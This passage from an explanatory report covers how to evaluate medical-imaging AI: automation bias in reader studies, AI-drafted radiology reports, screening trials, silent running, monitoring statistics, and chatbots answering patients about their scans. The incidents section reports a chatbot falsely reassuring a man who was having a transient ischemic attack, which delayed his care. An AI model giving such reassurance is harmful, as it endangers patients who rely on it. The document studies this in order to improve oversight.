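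| Silent running | The model answers on new patients, but their clinicians don't see the answers | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients and machines | How clinicians respond to the answers |
| Monitoring | The hospital tracks the model's results in everyday use | Whether something has changed since release | The cause of a change, without a comparison group |

A hospital would usually run a model silently before starting a trial, because silent running doesn't affect anyone's care.

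### Reader studies and automation bias

In a typical reader study, each clinician interprets every case twice, once with the model and once without, several weeks apart. Half of the clinicians start with the model, so that practice and memory don't favour either condition. The evaluator should also record how long each reading takes. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every flag.

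The cases must include some that the model gets wrong, or the study can't measure automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
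|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment shows how radiologists respond to a bad suggestion, but not how often they would see one in practice, since a product that was wrong on 30% of cases would be unlikely to reach a clinic.

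An overall accuracy figure can hide this effect. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of mammograms, the very experienced radiologists would score

0.95 × 82.3 + 0.05 × 45.5 = 80.5%,

less than two points below their score with perfect suggestions. Reports of reader studies should therefore give separate results for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

The hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs could show its radiologists 200 stored X-rays, including 30 with a collapsed lung that the model had missed. If they find 27 of the 30 without the model and 21 after seeing "no flag", the missing flag has made them miss six more. This effect matters even though a radiologist reads every X-ray, because a radiologist who trusts the flag may look less carefully at X-rays without one.

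### Radiologists using AI-drafted reports

Drafted reports seem to save time. In one reader study, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from a program called AIRead. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study*, the drafts cut the average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds (42%). This would save 48 minutes a day at a hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays daily.

The study also measured accuracy on a subset of 258 X-rays, according to HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that radiologists' sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the middle of the chest) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. An accompanying editorial noted that the program considers only single X-rays, whereas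 radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with earlier ones.

Time savings may be smaller on a normal working day. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a test of AI-drafted reports for all plain X-rays at one institution between November 2023 and April 2024. The researchers compared X-rays reported using the model with earlier ones of the same type. Their paper, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), reports that average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds (15.5%), and peer reviewers found no loss of quality. The program and timing method differed from those in the AIRead study, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

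Huang and colleagues also checked whether the drafts could flag unexpected collapsed lungs. Across 97,651 X-rays, specificity was 99.9%, so false alarms were rare, but sensitivity was 72.7%, below the 80% that the hospital in the example requires. Such cases are rare, so the sensitivity figure is probably based on few patients.

The largest recent comparison evaluated First Read, an investigational tool for drafting reports. Its maker, Aidoc, released the results on 30 November 2026 and calls the study preliminary. The study covered more than 20,000 cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent radiologists rated the finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts.

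| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc describes the differences in discrepancies as reductions of 45% and 31%, or 2 fewer per 100 CT reports and 1.5 fewer per 100 X-ray reports. This is encouraging, and chance is an unlikely explanation with so many cases. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups of cases were alike. If radiologists could choose when to use First Read, for instance, they might have used it more on simple scans.

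The fall from 4.4% to 2.4% is a net change, so the drafts may have caused some new discrepancies while preventing more. Aidoc acknowledges errors and automation bias as challenges for such tools, according to Hall's *Aidoc’s First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). To separate the discrepancies caused from those prevented, an evaluator would have to save each draft and count the wrong statements that radiologists signed. Peer review can also miss errors, because the reviewer may overlook the same small nodule as the first radiologist.

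### Randomised trials, and what mammography can't prove

The best trial evidence in medical imaging comes from software built for a single task. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read through the standard process, with two radiologists, or through an AI-supported one. In the AI-supported process, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores.

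Hernström and colleagues (2025) report results for 105,934 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which screening should have caught. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 show 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was no worse.

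The trial tested one program and one set of rules for acting on its risk score, so its results are not evidence about vision-language models, even those that read mammograms. A vision-language model has no equivalent score unless someone builds and tests one. Swedish screening also normally uses two readers, so the saving would be different where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

Results for one program may not carry over to another, even when both do the same task. US clinics adopted an earlier kind of mammography software, called computer-aided detection, after the FDA first approved it in 1998. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues compared mammograms read with and without the software, which had by then been in routine use for years. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without.

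More single-task tools now have evidence from everyday practice. For example, Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that an algorithm helped radiologists detect more brain aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). That supports buying the algorithm to help detect aneurysms, but to justify using a vision-language model to draft brain scan reports, a hospital would need a trial of those drafts.

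If such a trial randomizes individual scans, radiologists may learn from the drafts and apply what they learn to scans without one, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Randomizing whole weeks or hospitals avoids some of this but requires more patients. The trial must also use one version of the model throughout, and the developer may have replaced that version before the results appear.

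### What the MAI-DxO study tested

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a program that directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors. The simulated panel keeps a list of likely diseases, chooses questions and tests, challenges its own leading diagnosis and tracks the cost. The results, published in *Science* in October 2026, are impressive, but they cover the whole diagnostic process and don't measure image reading by itself.

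EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the AI then asked questions and ordered tests, and a second language model with the full case file supplied each result in words. Someone who ordered a chest CT received a description of the findings and didn't have to find the nodule on the scan. The simulation therefore didn't test image reading, which was often the hardest step for models in the radiology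 tests.

The 21 physicians in the earlier version were also at a disadvantage because they were generalists and could not consult colleagues, specialists or the internet. Allowing reference materials in the *Science* study raised physicians' accuracy by 14 points. The hard cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

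Most of the accuracy in that version came from the underlying model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel, at an estimated $7,850 in tests per case. The panel mainly helped by using far fewer expensive tests. With a cost-conscious version of the panel, o3 scored 79.9% for about $2,400 per case.

A different study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used records of real emergency patients. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). That study is closer to practice, but the model worked from written records, so it provides little evidence about scans either.

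### Silent running

Researchers will next test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients are expected to talk to the system. The researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) adds that the aim is to test how well the system sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms. The test amounts to silent running if the physicians don't see the system's assessments.

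Silent running can reveal problems that a stored test set misses. The hospital in the example would learn whether every new X-ray reaches the model, how long answers take overnight, and how many replies are unreadable. It would also see collapsed lungs at their true rate of about four a day, so it would have about 140 cases after 35 days.

The hospital has to decide in advance what to do if the silent model detects something that clinicians missed. It would be indefensible to leave a patient's collapsed lung untreated to protect the experiment. One solution is for a radiologist not involved in the patient's care to review disagreements every day and alert the treating doctor when necessary.

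To measure accuracy, someone has to recheck a random sample of the cases where the radiologist and the model both answered "no", as well as the cases where they disagreed. If both miss a collapsed lung, reviewing only the disagreements won't reveal the error.

### Patients who show their images to chatbots

Patients already ask chatbots about their scans, but nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many upload the images. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, a figure that doesn't separate images from text. Patients also have more reason to ask than before. Nearly half of radiology reports now reach the patient before the doctor who ordered the scan has seen them, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026).

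How often the answers mislead depends on the kind of image and the question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 missed about half of the cancers in a test with 100 photographs of skin lesions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten chatbots on back pain in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*. The chatbots' written recommendations followed medical guidelines 88.4% of the time, but the chatbots did poorly at identifying the main problem in spine scans. When the patient's history contradicted the scan, they tended to follow the history. The test had only five imaging cases, chosen to be difficult, so it can't give an error rate for ordinary uploads.

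The contrast still matters, because a patient who has received good written advice from a chatbot may trust its reading of a scan just as much. The image tests covered so far score the chatbot's answer but don't measure what the person decides to do. A proper test would give volunteers images with a known diagnosis, let half of the volunteers use a chatbot, and record whether they would see a doctor and how soon.

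### Disappearing warnings

Warnings in AI answers about medical images became much less common between 2023 and 2025, at least in some developers' products. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, each three times, with a question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted an answer as having a warning only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, so advice to see a doctor was not enough.

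They report that the average share of answers with a warning fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't match their detailed results for the four models of 2025:

| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

These twelve numbers average 10.4%. Warnings had declined almost to nothing for three of the developers, but Google's model still gave them often. Models were more likely to include a warning when the image showed something serious. More accurate models gave fewer warnings, perhaps only because newer models were both more accurate and less cautious in their wording.

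Later studies used broader definitions and got much higher figures. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, examined 908 answers to patients' written questions and found that 97% advised seeing a professional. In the back-pain study, which also counted such advice, 82.8% of answers to written questions had a warning, compared with 28% of answers about images. The 28% figure comes from 50 answers about the same five cases, but it is the closest thing to an update on images, and it suggests that warnings were still scarce in answers about images in November 2025.

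How a patient words a question may matter as much as which model they use. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o included a warning in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues found warnings in at most about 12% of the same model's answers on mammograms, and in almost none by late 2024. The studies used different versions of the model and different prompts, so an evaluator can't assume that a published rate will apply to a particular app.

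Patients also can't tell from a warning which answers to distrust. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented descriptions of eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often its answers to a case were potentially harmful and how often they carried a warning. Evaluators should therefore record separately whether an answer states the model's limits, whether it advises seeing a doctor, and whether the urgency is right, which matters most for someone with a melanoma.

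### Incidents and what monitoring would have caught

Google's 2024 paper on its Med-Gemini models contains a well-known error. It included an AI-written head CT report that mentioned an old infarct in the "basilar ganglia", a structure that doesn't exist. The name seems to mix up the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, with the basilar artery. The Verge reported in August 2025 that the paper's many authors had missed the error and that a neurologist outside the company pointed it out. Google described it as a misspelling.

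No patient was involved, but the same error in a hospital could send a doctor looking for a problem in the wrong place. A program that checks the anatomical terms in each draft against a standard medical dictionary would have caught it. The program would not catch "left" in place of "right", because both are valid terms.

Harm to a patient can be harder to detect. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024) describes a man who had double vision after a heart procedure and asked the chatbot about it. Its answer reassured him, and he waited before seeking help for a brief interruption of the blood supply to his brain. He had sent no image, but a patient could be reassured about a photograph of a mole in the same way. No hospital could have caught the error by monitoring its own software, because the conversation took place outside it. The developer could look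 for such errors by having clinicians review a sample of health conversations, and emergency departments could ask patients who arrive late whether they had consulted a chatbot.

A hospital that uses drafted reports should save the draft, the signed report and the model version for every scan. The share of drafts that radiologists edit is easy to track, but a fall from 40% to 20% could mean either that the drafts have improved or that radiologists have stopped checking them. To find out which, the hospital can have other radiologists read a random sample of scans without the draft and count the errors in the signed reports.

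### How many cases it takes to detect a doubled miss rate

Suppose the collapsed-lung model normally misses 10% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 20%, perhaps after it buys a new X-ray machine. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of collapsed lungs it needs is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

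where p₀ is the normal miss rate and p₁ the doubled one. This gives

(1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 86.

At the normal rate, the model would miss about 9 of the 86 collapsed lungs, and at the doubled rate about 17. Only 2% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, so the hospital needs about 4,300 X-rays, or three weeks' worth, to collect 86 that do.

| Miss rate | Collapsed lungs needed | X-rays needed | Days at 200 a day |
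|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 86 | 4,300 | 22 |
| 5% → 10% | 185 | 9,250 | 47 |
| 2% → 4% | 483 | 24,150 | 121 |

A better model is therefore harder to monitor, because its misses are rarer. The table also assumes that the hospital knows the normal miss rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier period of the same length, it needs 199 collapsed lungs in each period for the first row and 1,141 for the last.

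During those three weeks, about 17 patients with a collapsed lung would wait in the normal queue, 8 or 9 more than usual. When each miss could be fatal, waiting for statistical proof takes too long, so someone should investigate every miss as it occurs.

The daily number of flags gives a quicker signal, but only for some faults. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the model raises about 13.4 flags a day. If specificity drops to 90%, the number rises to 23.2, and staff will notice within days. If the miss rate doubles instead, the number falls only to 13.0, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

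Rerunning a fixed set of stored X-rays works better when a new version of the model causes the problem. The hospital could keep 100 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 100 without, and run every update on them before it goes live. If the old version found 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs and the new one finds 80, the hospital would know within the hour. This test can't detect a problem with a new X-ray machine, because the stored X-rays all came from the old ones.

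More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly signalling a rise in misses, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%. The hospital should decide beforehand how it will respond to an alarm. A sensible first step is to have a radiologist review the missed cases, and to switch the flag off if those cases share a cause, such as the new machine.
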